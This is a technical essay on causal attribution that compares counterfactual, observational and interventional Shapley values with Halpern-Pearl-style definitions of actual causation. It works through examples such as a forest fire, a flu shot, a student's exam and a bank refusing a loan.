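The name is a little misleading, because this effect can include influence that runs through other factors. If Z is empty, it is the natural total effect of X. The counterfactual Shapley value of X is the average of this addition over all orders of the candidates, where Z contains the factors that come before X in each order.

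These scores add up to the natural total effect of all the candidates together. To see why, take three factors in the order A, B, C. Replacing nothing changes nothing, so the additions are

NTE(A) + [NTE(A, B) − NTE(A)] + [NTE(A, B, C) − NTE(A, B)].

Every term cancels except NTE(A, B, C). Any other order gives the same total, so the average over orders does too. The argument works for any number of factors, whether or not they are independent.

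### The forest fire in full

Lee and colleagues describe the forest-fire model but do not report its scores, which follow from their definitions. As before, the actual unit has no other source with probability 0.95. In that case, the fire disappears whenever the baseline lacks one of the replaced factors. Otherwise, every effect is zero.

| Factors replaced | Probability that the baseline lacks at least one | Natural total effect (× 0.95) |
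|---|---|---|
| Lightning | 0.99 | 0.9405 |
| Dryness | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| Both | 0.995 | 0.94525 |

The method averages over only two orders. In each, the factor that comes first gets its own natural total effect, and the other gets the rest of the total.

| Order | Added by lightning | Added by dryness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning first | 0.9405 | 0.00475 | 0.94525 |
| Dryness first | 0.47025 | 0.475 | 0.94525 |
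| Average | 0.705 | 0.240 | 0.945 |

Lightning therefore scores about 0.705 and dryness about 0.240. Both factors were equally necessary for the fire, and their scores differ only because lightning is absent from the baseline more often than dryness is. The scores are not probabilities that each factor caused the fire.

If the baseline lacks only one of the two factors, lightning or dryness, that factor gets all the credit. If it lacks both, they share the credit equally, because either replacement alone would have prevented the fire. The baseline lacks only lightning with probability 0.495 and lacks both with the same probability, so lightning's score is 0.95 × (0.495 + 0.2475), or about 0.705. Dryness is the only missing factor in just 0.5% of baselines, so nearly all of its score comes from its half of the shared credit.

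### Why three methods agree on this fire

The observational and interventional methods start from the average probability of fire and add the actual values one at a time. A forest burns with probability 0.05475 overall, 0.525 when lightning strikes, 0.0595 when it is dry, and 1 when both hold. If lightning comes first, it adds 0.47025 and dryness then adds 0.475. If dryness comes first, it adds 0.00475 and lightning then adds 0.9405. Averaged over the two orders, lightning again gets 0.705 and dryness 0.240.

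These are the same four numbers as before, with the orders reversed. The counterfactual method starts from the forest that burned and removes the actual values, so lightning adds the same amount when it comes first in one calculation as when it comes last in the other. Asymmetric Shapley values are also the same for this fire, because neither lightning nor dryness causes the other, so both orders count.

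The agreement depends on features of the example. Lightning and dryness do not influence each other, and they share no cause with each other or with the other source, so observing a factor changes the probability of fire just as setting it would. The evidence also leaves the probability of another source at 5%, as in any other forest.

Confounding occurs when a hidden factor influences both a candidate and something else that affects the outcome. It makes the observational and interventional scores differ. It can also make the interventional and counterfactual scores differ, because the candidate's actual value is then evidence about how the outcome would respond in this case.

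The outcome can be evidence of this kind even without confounding. Suppose lightning struck a wet forest and the forest burned. In the model, this fire must have had another source, so it would have happened regardless of lightning or dryness, and both counterfactual scores are zero. The observational and interventional methods both assign 0.235 to lightning and −0.240 to the lack of dryness. These scores add up to −0.00475, the difference between the 5% chance of fire in a wet forest struck by lightning and the 5.475% chance in forests generally. The total describes the risk to forests of this kind without taking into account that this one burned.

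### The score of a single binary cause

With only one candidate there is only one order, so its counterfactual score equals its natural total effect. Let the cause be present and the event have happened, so that both X and Y equal 1. With probability P(X = 1), the baseline also contains the cause, and replacing one with the other leaves the event in place. With probability P(X = 0), the baseline lacks the cause. The event then still occurs with probability 1 − PN. Therefore

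score = 1 − [P(X = 1) × 1 + P(X = 0) × (1 − PN)] = P(X = 0) × PN.

The score is the probability that the cause is absent in the population times the probability that it was necessary in this case. We can multiply the two because the baseline is drawn independently of the actual unit. A cause that is nearly always present scores close to zero even if it was certainly necessary, as oxygen was for the fire.

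Without confounding, the observational and interventional scores of a single binary cause multiply the same probability of absence as the counterfactual score, but by the cause's average effect in the population instead of the probability of necessity. Suppose lightning is the only candidate, and we know that it struck and that the forest burned, but not whether the forest was dry. On average, lightning raises the chance of fire from 0.05 to 0.525, so its observational and interventional scores are both 0.99 × 0.475, or about 0.470. Its counterfactual score is 0.99 × 0.905, or about 0.896, because the fire is strong evidence that the forest was dry and therefore that it would not have burned without lightning. Learning that the forest was dry raises this score to 0.9405. If dryness is then added as a candidate, lightning's score falls to 0.705, even though the fire and the evidence are the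 same.

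## Testing admissibility: is credit given only to possible causes?

Causal admissibility determines only which factors must score zero, not whether lightning should score 0.94 or 0.705. We can therefore test a method by checking what score it gives to a factor that could not have made a difference to the event. Lee and colleagues provide three such factors: shark attacks, a good night's sleep and a flu shot.

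### The requirement in symbols

Take a why-query with an event Y = y, evidence E = e and a list of candidates. One candidate, X, has the actual value x. It could have made a difference if there is

- a unit u that agrees with the evidence,
- a set Z of other candidates, possibly empty, with some values z′, and
- an alternative value x′ for X,

such that Y<sub>z′,x′</sub>(u) ≠ Y<sub>z′,x</sub>(u). If no such combination exists, an admissible attribution must give X a score of zero.

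When Z is empty, this is close to the but-for test. Allowing other values for the other candidates loosens the condition, so backup causes also count as possible causes.

Lee and colleagues print a slightly different condition, in which Z always contains every other candidate, but that can't be what they meant. Suppose sleep affects a student's exam score, and the exam score alone determines how she does in the class. With the exam score fixed, sleep can't change how she does, so the printed condition would require giving sleep zero credit even if she failed because she had been up all night. Their proof and their discussion of the exam example allow Z to be any set of other candidates, as does the restatement by Li and colleagues.

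### Possible causes and established causes

Admissibility rests on the idea that a cause makes a difference to its effect. Philosophers disagree about what else a cause must do, but according to Li and colleagues, the major definitions of actual causation all require that changing the cause changes the outcome under some setting of the other variables. If they are right, people who favour different definitions can all accept admissibility, because a factor that fails this condition is not a cause under any of them.

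The but-for test in law also excludes factors that made no difference. If a patient would have died whatever the doctor did, the doctor's mistake was not a but-for cause of the death, however dangerous such mistakes usually are. But a court has to decide whether the mistake did make a difference to this patient, whereas for admissibility it is enough that the mistake could have made a difference, given what we know.

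The forest fire shows why the requirement is this lenient. Even when we know about the lightning, the dryness and the fire, there is a 5% chance that the forest would have burned without either factor. If only established causes could get credit, lightning would score zero because of that chance. If only factors that actually made a difference could get credit, nobody could apply the rule, because nobody observes the background factors. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) similarly defines an explanation relative to a set of contexts, which correspond to units here.

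A factor may receive a nonzero score if there is even a tiny chance that it made a difference. More evidence makes the requirement stricter, because fewer units are consistent with it. For example, in the wet forest that burned after a lightning strike, lightning could not have made a difference, so its observational and interventional scores of 0.235 violate the requirement.

### Shark attacks and ice-cream profits

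Analysts want to know why profits from ice cream were high one month. Sales and shark attacks were also high that month. In the model, a hidden factor, such as hot weather, is present half the time. Sales and shark attacks are high exactly when it is present, and profit is high exactly when sales are. This story illustrates Janzing and colleagues' example of the copied input, with sales as the input that affects profit and shark attacks as the copy that has no effect.

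Shark attacks have no influence on sales or profit in any unit, so an admissible score for them must be zero. The observational score is inadmissible because it gives them ¼. As with the copied input, they add ½ when they come first and nothing when sales come first. The interventional score is 0, because setting shark attacks to high would not affect profit in either order. The counterfactual score is also 0, because replacing the number of shark attacks never changes the profit.

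### Sleep and exam scores

Alice slept well before her exam, scored high and did well in the class. Interventions solve the shark problem, but they don't settle whether she did well in the class because she slept well.

In the model, half of the students have good study habits, and these are the same students who sleep well. The students are also divided into four equally common types. Type 1 always scores low on the exam and type 4 always scores high. Types 2 and 3 score high if they sleep well or have good study habits. Doing well in the class is the same as scoring high on the exam.

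| Study habits | Sleep | Type | Result | Result if sleep had been the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 1 | low | low |
| good | good | 2 or 3 | high | high |
| good | good | 4 | high | high |
| poor | bad | 1 | low | low |
| poor | bad | 2 or 3 | low | high |
| poor | bad | 4 | high | high |

Alice belongs in the second or third row. If she had slept badly, her study habits (or her type) would still have given her a high score. Sleep could not have made a difference to her result, so it must receive zero credit.

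Half of all students do well, compared with three quarters of those who sleep well. If sleep comes first, its observational contribution is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. If the exam score comes first, it determines the result, and sleep adds nothing. Sleep's observational score is the average of these two contributions, 0.125.

For the interventional score, we suppose that everyone slept well. Types 2, 3 and 4 would then do well, which is again three quarters of students, so the score is again 0.125. The whole gain comes from the fifth row, the students with poor habits who slept badly, and Alice isn't one of them.

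The counterfactual method considers only students who match Alice. Swapping her night's sleep for a random student's changes nothing, whether or not we have already replaced her exam score. Sleep therefore gets 0 credit, and the exam score gets the full 0.5.

The method does give sleep credit for some students, such as one who slept badly and scored low. She could be type 1, 2 or 3, and a good night's sleep would have changed the result for two of these types. Half of baseline students slept well, so replacing her sleep with that of a random baseline student gives her a good result with probability ⅓. Sleep contributes −⅓ when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its score is the average, −⅙. The condition as Lee and colleagues printed it would forbid this score.

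### The flu shot

The last case has one candidate cause and no hidden factor that influences both cause and effect. Alice gets a flu shot but catches the flu anyway, and wonders why. The shot never causes the flu and often prevents it. One person in ten gets the shot in each of the following groups.

| Share of people | Flu without the shot | Flu with the shot |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | no | no |
| 90% | yes | no |
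| 1% | yes | yes |

Let Y = 1 mean that a person gets the flu. (Lee and colleagues write Alice's flu as Y = 0, but with that coding their numbers would make the shot give 90% of people the flu.)

Alice had the shot and still got the flu, so she belongs to the last 1%. She would also have caught it without the shot, so the probability of necessity is 0 and the shot must score zero.

Among all people, the risk of flu is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.91 = 0.82. Among those who had the shot, it is 0.01. The observational score is the difference, 0.01 − 0.82 = −0.81. The interventional score is the same, because people in every group are equally likely to have had the shot. The counterfactual score is the probability that the baseline person had no shot multiplied by the probability of necessity, which is 0.9 × 0 = 0.

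Observational and interventional scores are usually applied to programs whose inputs fully determine the output, so Lee and colleagues add a predictor that simply repeats whether Alice has the flu, with the flu itself as a second candidate. The shot's score is then half as large, −0.405, but still not zero.

The shot did nothing to hold back the flu in Alice's case. A score of −0.81 might seem to mean that she caught the flu despite the shot. That is reasonable to say when a precaution usually works, but it describes how surprising her illness was rather than any effect of the shot.

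### The population and the case

In all three examples, the inadmissible scores describe a population, while the question is about one month or one person. The observational score for sharks describes which months tend to be profitable. The interventional scores measure the average effect of good sleep on students and of the flu shot on people. In their other small examples, Lee and colleagues likewise attribute the problem to the two methods averaging over all units, including those that the evidence has ruled out.

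The null-player axiom gives a score of zero to any player who adds nothing to any group. It does not guarantee admissibility, because all three kinds of Shapley value satisfy it but each applies it to a different game. Sharks are not a null player in the observational game, because learning about them raises the expected profit. The flu shot is not a null player in the interventional game, because giving people the shot lowers the average risk. In the counterfactual game, the worth of a group is its natural total effect in the units that fit the evidence. A factor that could not have made a difference in any of those units adds nothing to any group, so the axiom correctly gives it a score of zero.

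The interventional game gives a weaker guarantee, that a factor scores zero if it makes no difference in any unit, whether or not the unit fits the evidence. This ensures a zero score for the sharks, but not for sleep or the flu shot.

Even the weaker guarantee is useful. Li and colleagues describe a game in which a program's first move leads to a "skill" branch or a "luck" branch. On the luck branch, chance decides the reward whatever the program does next, so its last move should get no credit. Of the methods they compared, only their own and the advantage gave that move zero credit. The advantage is a standard measure of how much better an action is than the program's average in the same position.

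Zečević, Dhami and colleagues (2021) argue in *Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models* that existing explanation methods can give non-causal answers even when they have a causal model. Their example is Hans, an elderly patient with below-average mobility. Their own method answers that his mobility is low because of his poor health, which is mostly due to his age, despite his good diet. The method compares Hans with population averages and uses the average effect of each factor.

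Relying on average effects is harmless in Hans's example, which assumes a linear model where an extra year of age has the same effect on everyone. A factor that makes a difference on average then also makes one in each case. But the flu shot protects 90% of people and does nothing for the rest, so relying on its average effect can give it credit even when it did nothing for the person asking.

### Why counterfactual Shapley values pass

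Suppose that X could not have made a difference. Take any unit u that fits the evidence, any baseline unit u′ and any order of the candidates. Let Z be the set of candidates that come before X in that order. By the definitions of the natural total effect and the generalized direct effect, X adds

GDE<sub>Z</sub>(X) = Y<sub>Z(u′)</sub>(u) − Y<sub>Z(u′), X(u′)</sub>(u).

The second term sets X to its baseline value, while the first lets X take the value the equations give it, which we call x\*. Setting X to x\* in the first term would change nothing, so we can write that term as Y<sub>Z(u′), x\*</sub>(u).

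Both terms now hold Z at the same values and differ only in the value of X. By assumption, changing X cannot change the outcome in this unit, whatever values the other candidates have, so the two terms are equal and X adds zero. The counterfactual Shapley value is the average of these additions over all orders, all baselines and all units that fit the evidence, so it is also zero.

The proof depends on averaging only over units that fit the evidence. If we drew the actual unit from the whole population, following the misprinted equation in Lee and colleagues' main text, sleep would score −1/16 in Alice's case. The proof also assumes that the causal model is correct. If the model wrongly omits an effect of sleep on exam scores, giving sleep a score of zero will be wrong about Alice even though it is admissible under the model.

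### Do population-based scores answer a different question?

A good defence of the other methods is that they shouldn't be judged as answers to Alice's question. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) says of the different versions that "each is the right answer to a different question". *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) similarly argues that the right choice between the observational and interventional versions depends on the application.

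Someone checking a program may want to know which inputs it uses. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that the interventional version gives credit only to features that the model uses, which makes it "true to the model". Someone studying a disease may care more about patterns in the data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) gives an example from gene expression in blood cancer, where the observational version identified more of the true underlying variables.

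Giving credit to a feature with no effect of its own can be useful. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that some researchers regard this as an advantage because they want to detect indirect influence. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a lender's decisions correlate with race even if the lending program uses postcodes rather than race as an input.

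Interventional scores also suit questions about policy. Jung and colleagues introduce causal inference as a way to estimate the expected outcome of fixing the inputs at certain values. A health official deciding whether to offer flu shots needs to know that they greatly reduce the average risk, and Alice's score of zero would badly mislead that official.

The defence succeeds completely for one kind of question, in which we want to explain the output of a program that involves no chance and the candidates are all of its direct inputs. Such a program gives the same output for the same inputs in every unit, so the relation between inputs and output in the population also holds in the individual case. An input that could not have made a difference is one that the program ignores, and Janzing and colleagues' interventional version gives it zero credit.

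Their version would also give zero to Alice's sleep if we treat her class result as the output of a program that reads only the exam score. The score of 0.125 comes from the version that lets sleep affect the exam, as Heskes and colleagues recommend. But the zero doesn't count in the method's favor, because sleep would score zero for every student, including those who would have got a good result if they had slept well.

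The defence is weaker when someone offers a population-based score as the reason for a single outcome. Heskes and colleagues, for instance, present their scores as explanations of individual predictions and want them to reflect causal relationships in the world. Readers may not notice which question is being answered. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that observational and interventional scores are answers to questions that look identical in an explanation but have different meanings. The figure of −0.81 correctly compares the risk with the shot to the risk in general, but it is wrong as a measure of what the shot did to Alice.

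The same mistake can occur with a program. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise coloured digits, using images in which hue was strongly correlated with the digit and every zero was white. Changing the hue of a white digit does nothing, so hue could not have affected how the classifier classified a zero. The interventional method still gave hue a nonzero score for zeros. The candidate causes were the hue and the digit, which affect the classifier only through the image. The score was an average that included other digits, whose colour did matter. For the counterfactual score, Lee and colleagues calculated a range of possible values, which always included a score of 0 for images of zeros. They built the example themselves and knew the right answer in advance, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how often it arises in practice.

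## Backup causes and pathways that were never used

In a story Lewis told in 2000, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's rock flies through the place where the bottle had been. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. The natural verdict is that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not.

In what philosophers call preemption, one cause brings about the effect and thereby stops a backup from doing so. When Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would otherwise have broken, neither throw passes the but-for test, because the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. Admissibility does not separate the two throws either, because it allows credit for any factor that would have made a difference under some setting of the other candidates. Billy's throw would have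 made a difference if Suzy had not thrown, so it may score above zero even though his rock never touched the bottle.

Lewis's chains of dependence solve an easier version of the problem, in which Billy throws only if Suzy does not, and puts his rock down when he sees her throw. The shattering then depends on her rock's flight, because no other rock is on its way by that time, and the flight depends on her throw. Andreas and Günther (2022) explain in *Actual Causation* why this solution fails when both children throw. If Suzy's rock had missed, Billy's would have hit, so the shattering does not depend on her rock's flight and the chain is broken. Treating a shattering a moment later as a different event would restore the dependence, but it would also make anything that slightly hurries or delays an event one of its causes.

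### Halpern and Pearl's actual cause

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause in 2005 that uses structural equations, and Halpern modified it in 2015. For the bottle, the equations are:

- Suzy's rock hits = Suzy throws;
- Billy's rock hits = Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit;
- the bottle shatters = Suzy's rock hits or Billy's rock hits.

In the modified definition, a set of factors C with actual values c is an actual cause of Y = y in unit u if there is a set T of other variables, with actual values t, that satisfies three clauses:

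- Factivity: in u, the factors in C really have the values c, and Y really equals y.
- Necessity: for some alternative values c′, Y<sub>c′,t</sub>(u) ≠ y. In words, changing C changes the outcome while we hold the variables in T at their actual values.
- Minimality: no smaller part of C satisfies the first two clauses.

If T is empty, the second clause is the but-for test. The definition also lets us hold part of what happened fixed. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so we hold "Billy's rock hits" at "no" and take away Suzy's throw. The bottle then survives, so Suzy's throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw would matter only if Suzy's rock missed. Her rock hit, so we cannot hold it at "misses", and his throw is not a cause.

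Admissibility is more permissive than this because it lets us set the other candidates to any values at all, including values they never had.

The original 2005 definition also allowed non-actual values, subject to further conditions, and the change matters when two causes act at once. Suppose two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same time and either bullet would have killed him. Under the original definition, each shot is a cause. Under the modified one, only the pair of shots is a cause, because the prisoner would still die if only one of the shots were removed. Halpern calls each shot part of a cause.

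In 2004, Chockler and Halpern turned the original idea into a number, the degree of responsibility. It equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other variables we must change from their actual values before the outcome depends on the candidate. With two soldiers, we must remove one other shot, so each soldier's responsibility is ½. With ten soldiers, it is 1/10. A but-for cause gets 1, so when lightning starts a fire in a dry forest with no campfire, lightning and dryness get 1 each. Responsibility doesn't depend on how rare either of them is, and the scores need not add up to a fixed total.

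### A rival analysis

Andreas and Günther reject the strategy of taking the cause away. They start by forgetting things. Remove enough information about what happened that the equations no longer settle whether the effect occurred. Then put in the cause and see whether the effect follows. Their test for a single cause has three conditions:

1. The cause and the effect both occurred.
2. Some partial description of what happened leaves the effect open, and setting the cause then makes the effect occur. This must remain true if we also hold any of the actual facts fixed.
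3. No partial description that omits the cause and leaves the effect open is such that the cause's absence would make the effect occur.

If we know only that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle may or may not have shattered. If we add Suzy's throw, it shatters. Billy's throw fails the second condition because it could shatter the bottle only if his rock hit it, and we can hold fixed the fact that it did not.

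The two approaches agree about Suzy but disagree about other cases. In one, a train is heading for a station when someone flips a switch, sending it down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks join again further on, so the train arrives either way. In another, a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking lets him continue his hike.

| Case | Candidate cause | Lewis (1973) | Halpern (2015) | Andreas and Günther |
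|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | Suzy's throw | no | yes | yes |
| Two soldiers | each shot | no | only the pair | yes |
| Railway | flipping the switch | yes | yes | no |
| Hiker | the boulder's fall | yes | yes | no |

Halpern's definition gives the wrong answer for the railway because of the same step that gave the right answer for Suzy. The train did not use the left-hand track, so the definition lets us hold "the train is on the left-hand track" at "no". If we then unflip the switch, the train is on neither track and never arrives, so flipping the switch counts as a cause of its arrival. Andreas and Günther think that definitions of this kind cannot avoid the problem, because they need to hold variables fixed to handle preemption, and doing so produces false causes in cases like the railway.

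Andreas and Günther's analysis fits all the verdicts they consider intuitive, but they chose the cases, and they concede that it gets another case wrong. Suppose a woman takes an antidote although nobody has poisoned her. She survives if she takes the antidote or nobody poisons her, and both are true, so the equation has the same form as the one for the two soldiers. If the analysis counts each soldier's shot as a cause of the death, it must also count the antidote as a cause of her survival. To tell such cases apart, Halpern and others add information about what is normal. Andreas and Günther suspect that the analysis needs to distinguish events from absences.

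What admissibility requires in the railway example depends on which candidate causes are listed. If flipping the switch is the only candidate, it could not have made a difference, so it must score zero. If "the train is on the left-hand track" is also a candidate, admissibility allows the flip to receive credit. The flip's counterfactual Shapley value is still zero, because in every baseline the train is on one track or the other. But if we add "the train is on the right-hand track" as a third candidate, and people flip the switch half the time, the flip scores −1/12, as though it had held the train back.

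### Alice at the bank

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* describes a bank that checks an applicant's credit only if the applicant is a man and rejects all women outright. Alice has bad credit. She applies for a loan, and the bank refuses. The equations are:

- the bank checks credit = the applicant is a man;
- the applicant fails a check = the bank checks credit and the credit is bad;
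- the bank grants the loan = the applicant is a man and has not failed a check.

The bank never looked at Alice's credit, so her gender seems to be the reason it refused her. The but-for test misses this because if she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and refused her for that instead. Good credit alone wouldn't have changed the outcome either, since the bank would still have refused her for being a woman.

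Under Halpern's definition, Alice's gender is an actual cause of the refusal and her credit is not, as expected. If we hold "fails a check" at its actual value, "no", and change her gender, she gets the loan. Changing her credit would not get her the loan, whichever variables we hold at their actual values. Andreas and Günther's conditions give the same result, because bad credit could lead to a refusal only through a failed check, and Alice did not fail one.

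Counterfactual Shapley values behave differently. The figures below come from applying Lee and colleagues' definitions to the bank, assuming that half of applicants are men, half have good credit, and the two are independent. These figures appear in neither paper.

The candidates are gender and credit, and a refusal counts as 1. Replacing only Alice's gender with a random applicant's never gets her the loan, and neither does replacing only her credit. Replacing both gets her the loan when the random applicant is a man with good credit, which happens a quarter of the time. Whichever factor is replaced second adds 0.25, so gender and credit each score 0.125 when averaged over the two orders.

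These two candidates must tie, because the method uses only the facts that the bank refuses anyone who is a woman or has bad credit and that Alice is a woman with bad credit. The prisoner example has the same structure, since the prisoner dies if either soldier shoots, and both do. The calculation doesn't show that only one of Alice's two disadvantages affected the bank's decision.

Now add "fails a check" as a third candidate.

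| Factors replaced | Natural total effect |
|---|---|
| Gender and credit | 0.25 |
| Gender and failing a check | 0.25 |
| All three | 0.25 |
| Any one alone, or credit and failing a check | 0 |

The second row is new. A man with good credit has not failed a check, so if Alice is given both his gender and his clean record, the bank grants the loan even though her own credit is still bad. The method happens to change her gender while keeping "fails a check" at "no", as Halpern's definition does by design.

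Gender now adds 0.25 in every order except the two where it comes first, so it scores 4/6 × 0.25, or about 0.167. Credit adds 0.25 in only one of the six orders, gender then credit then the check, so it scores about 0.042. Failing the check scores the same, and the total is still 0.25.

Adding the third candidate broke the tie between Alice's gender and her credit, and made her gender score four times as high, although nothing about the bank or Alice had changed. The same thing happens with the bottle. If each child throws half the time, the two throws score 0.125 each, and adding "Billy's rock hits" as a candidate raises Suzy's throw to 0.167 and lowers Billy's to 0.042. Someone who wants the scores to reflect which pathway was in use must include the variables that record it, but none of the three requirements makes this mandatory. Even with the extra variable, Alice's credit scores above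 zero. Admissibility doesn't rule it out, because her credit would have mattered if she had been a man.

### Probabilistic causal impact

The bank example comes from *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, which proposes a score called probabilistic causal impact (PCI). PCI applies Halpern's idea of holding variables fixed to probabilistic models. The paper lists four minimum requirements for an attribution method. It should assign credit according to what interventions would do, take account of which pathways were active in the particular case, work for random and continuous variables, and be possible to estimate by sampling.

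For a yes-or-no outcome, we can estimate PCI by repeating a simple procedure many times:

1. Draw the background factors at random.
2. Pick at random which candidates to change and which other variables to hold at their actual values.
3. Run the model twice, once with the chosen candidates at their actual values and once with them at alternative values.

A round counts in favour of every chosen candidate if the first run gives the actual outcome and the second does not. A candidate's score is the share of all rounds that count in its favour. Halpern checks whether any set of held variables reveals a dependence, while PCI measures how much of the weight falls on sets that do.

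Weighting can make freak circumstances count for less. A man drops a lit match beside a petrol pump and starts a fire. Another drops his match far away, where it lights the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to a petrol station and starts a fire there. A yes-or-no definition treats both men as causes of a fire. If the squirrel's detour gets little weight, the second man bears less of the responsibility. Weighting also replaces Chockler and Halpern's fixed formula by letting the user decide how much weight larger sets of variables get.

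The paper also tests PCI on a less rigid bank, which checks 20% of women and 90% of men, rejects everyone it does not check, and occasionally overrides the result of a check. The bank also rejects Bob, a man with bad credit. This case adds seven requirements: gender and credit should both score above zero for both applicants, gender should outrank credit for Alice, credit should outrank gender for Bob, and gender should score higher for Alice than for Bob.

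| | Alice's gender | Alice's credit | Bob's gender | Bob's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of necessity | 0.045 | 0.180 | 0 | 0.900 |
| PCI, nothing held fixed | 0.210 | 0.240 | 0.038 | 0.228 |
| PCI, sometimes holding "fails a check" fixed | 0.263 | 0.199 | 0.019 | 0.119 |

Only the last row meets all seven. The probability of necessity is low for Alice's gender because a man with her credit would have got the loan only if the bank had checked him and then overlooked the result, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.05. (The published PCI figures count the chance of picking a candidate twice. By the paper's own definition, Alice's scores in the last row should be 0.394 and 0.298, which leaves the ranking unchanged.)

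The same people wrote the example, the requirements and the method, so meeting all seven requirements is weak evidence that PCI is right in general. The more ambitious claim is a theorem that, for suitable choices of the weighting and of the alternative values, a combination of factors scores above zero exactly when it is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. The results on this connection also assume that the candidates and the held variables are drawn separately.

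Applying PCI to the original bank, where nothing is left to chance, shows why these conditions matter. The paper's weighting for the bank picks gender, credit or both with equal probability, and holds "fails a check" fixed half the time. Alice's gender then scores ½ and her credit ⅓, although her credit is not an actual cause. Credit gets its score from rounds that change both factors, including rounds in which changing gender alone would have been enough. Halpern's minimality clause exists to remove such redundant factors. If we change only one candidate per round, her credit correctly scores zero. But then each of the two soldiers also scores zero, because neither soldier's shot makes a difference if the other still fires.

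PCI can also violate the admissibility requirement. With a single yes-or-no candidate and nothing held fixed, PCI equals Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is a share of the whole population. In the exam example, a quarter of students would do well with good sleep and badly without it, so good sleep scores 0.25 even for a student whose study habits made sleep irrelevant.

PCI passed all ten reported comparisons on a model of the standard cases, which contained a plain cause, a pair of overdetermining causes, a preempted cause and an irrelevant factor. For the comparisons between causes, passing required only a difference larger than sampling noise, which could still be small. A second test used a scaled-up version of the rock-throwing problem, with an hour of computing time for each size. An exhaustive search for actual causes ran out of time at about 17 variables. PCI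 reached between 73 and 145 variables, depending on the set-up, and was right more than 85% of the time up to about 60.

Sampling is faster, but it can miss a rare set of held variables that matters, or dilute its effect among many that do not. In the worst case, finding that set takes as long as an exhaustive search. PCI also needs a complete causal model with probabilities, and the user has to choose the candidates, the variables to hold, the weighting, the alternative values and the scoring rule. According to the paper, there is no general principle for how many factors to change at once, and it recommends checking whether the ranking survives a different choice. In Alice's case, that choice determines whether her credit gets a third or nothing.

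### Is a score a verdict?

A defender of counterfactual Shapley values could argue that they measure how much a factor could have contributed, and that a positive score does not mean the factor was a cause.

This is convincing when we don't know what happened. In the less rigid bank, there is a 20% chance that someone checked Alice's credit, in which case her bad credit was the reason for the refusal. A small positive score fairly expresses that doubt.

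In the original bank, we have no doubt about the case, because only one unit fits the evidence, and in that unit nobody looked at her credit. Her credit scores 0.125 only because we imagined her as a man. "Could have made a difference" therefore covers both ignorance about the case and imagined changes to other factors, and a score can be justified as an expression of doubt only when it comes from ignorance.

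People can still learn something useful from imagined changes. Alice may want to know that the bank would have turned her down even if it had treated her as a man. And a rule that uses only the actual values has trouble counting each soldier's shot as a cause, as does Halpern's modified definition. In principle, a test can count each shot as a cause and still exclude Alice's credit, because Andreas and Günther's test does both. But their test gives only a yes or a no and doesn't accommodate probabilities.

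Lee and colleagues, however, claim that their scores show more than possible contribution. They say that a factor that fails their condition has an "absence of causation", and they present the scores as a summary of the event's causal history. But Alice's credit played no part in the history of her refusal. If she took the bank to court, it could use the two equal scores of 0.125 to argue that her credit was as much to blame as her gender.

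## Testing explanatory power: is any possible cause left at zero?

A rule that gives every factor a score of zero is admissible but useless. Lee and colleagues state the requirement that excludes it, explanatory power, in two forms:

- Strong form: for every why-query and every candidate, if any admissible attribution gives the candidate a non-zero score, this one does too.
- Weak form: the same holds for almost all causal models. There may be exceptions, but someone who drew a model at random would have zero probability of drawing one.

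They prove only the weak form for their own counterfactual Shapley values.

### The two requirements together

The strong form covers every admissible attribution, but it can be checked using just one of them. A candidate is a possible cause if changing it would change the outcome in some unit that fits the evidence, under some setting of the other candidates. The attribution that gives every possible cause a score of 1 and everything else 0 is admissible by construction, so any attribution with strong explanatory power must also give every possible cause a non-zero score. Admissibility requires a zero for everything else, so an attribution that meets both requirements gives non-zero scores to exactly the possible causes.

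Neither requirement is enough on its own. A rule that gives everything a score of 1 has strong explanatory power, but it also counts shark attacks as a cause of ice-cream profits. Li and colleagues use a requirement they call causal power, which compares no attributions and only requires that every possible cause get a non-zero score.

The joint result settles which factors score zero and nothing else. The rule that scores 1 or 0 passes, although it cannot separate lightning from dryness or a help from a hindrance. (Li and colleagues add a further requirement on the size of effects.)

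The strong form also requires a non-zero score for backup causes, which is awkward. Alice's bad credit played no part in the bank's refusal, but it is a possible cause because it would have mattered if she had been a man. Admissibility allows it a non-zero score but doesn't require one, as the strong form does. The same is true of Billy's throw at the bottle. Anyone who thinks Billy should get zero has to change the requirements, and admissibility is the easiest one to change. If admissible attributions could give non-zero scores only to actual causes, the strong form would no longer require them for backup causes, because it requires a non-zero score only where some admissible attribution gives one.

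### Rain and a sprinkler

It is raining, the sprinkler is on, and the grass is wet. Either one alone would have wet the grass, so neither passes the but-for test. A rule that scores each factor by its probability of passing that test gives both zero. The rule is admissible, but it leaves the wet grass unexplained.

Counterfactual Shapley values avoid this because they also replace several factors at once. Lee and colleagues don't give scores for this example, but we can calculate them. Suppose it rains with probability p and, independently, the sprinkler runs with probability q.

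| Factors replaced | Natural total effect |
|---|---|
| Rain | 0 |
| Sprinkler | 0 |
| Both | (1 − p)(1 − q) |

Replacing both factors dries the grass only if the baseline day had neither rain nor sprinkler. Whichever factor we replace second adds the whole effect, so averaging over the two orders gives each factor a score of (1 − p)(1 − q)/2. If it rains on one day in five (p = 0.2) and the sprinkler runs on half of all days (q = 0.5), each factor scores 0.8 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.2.

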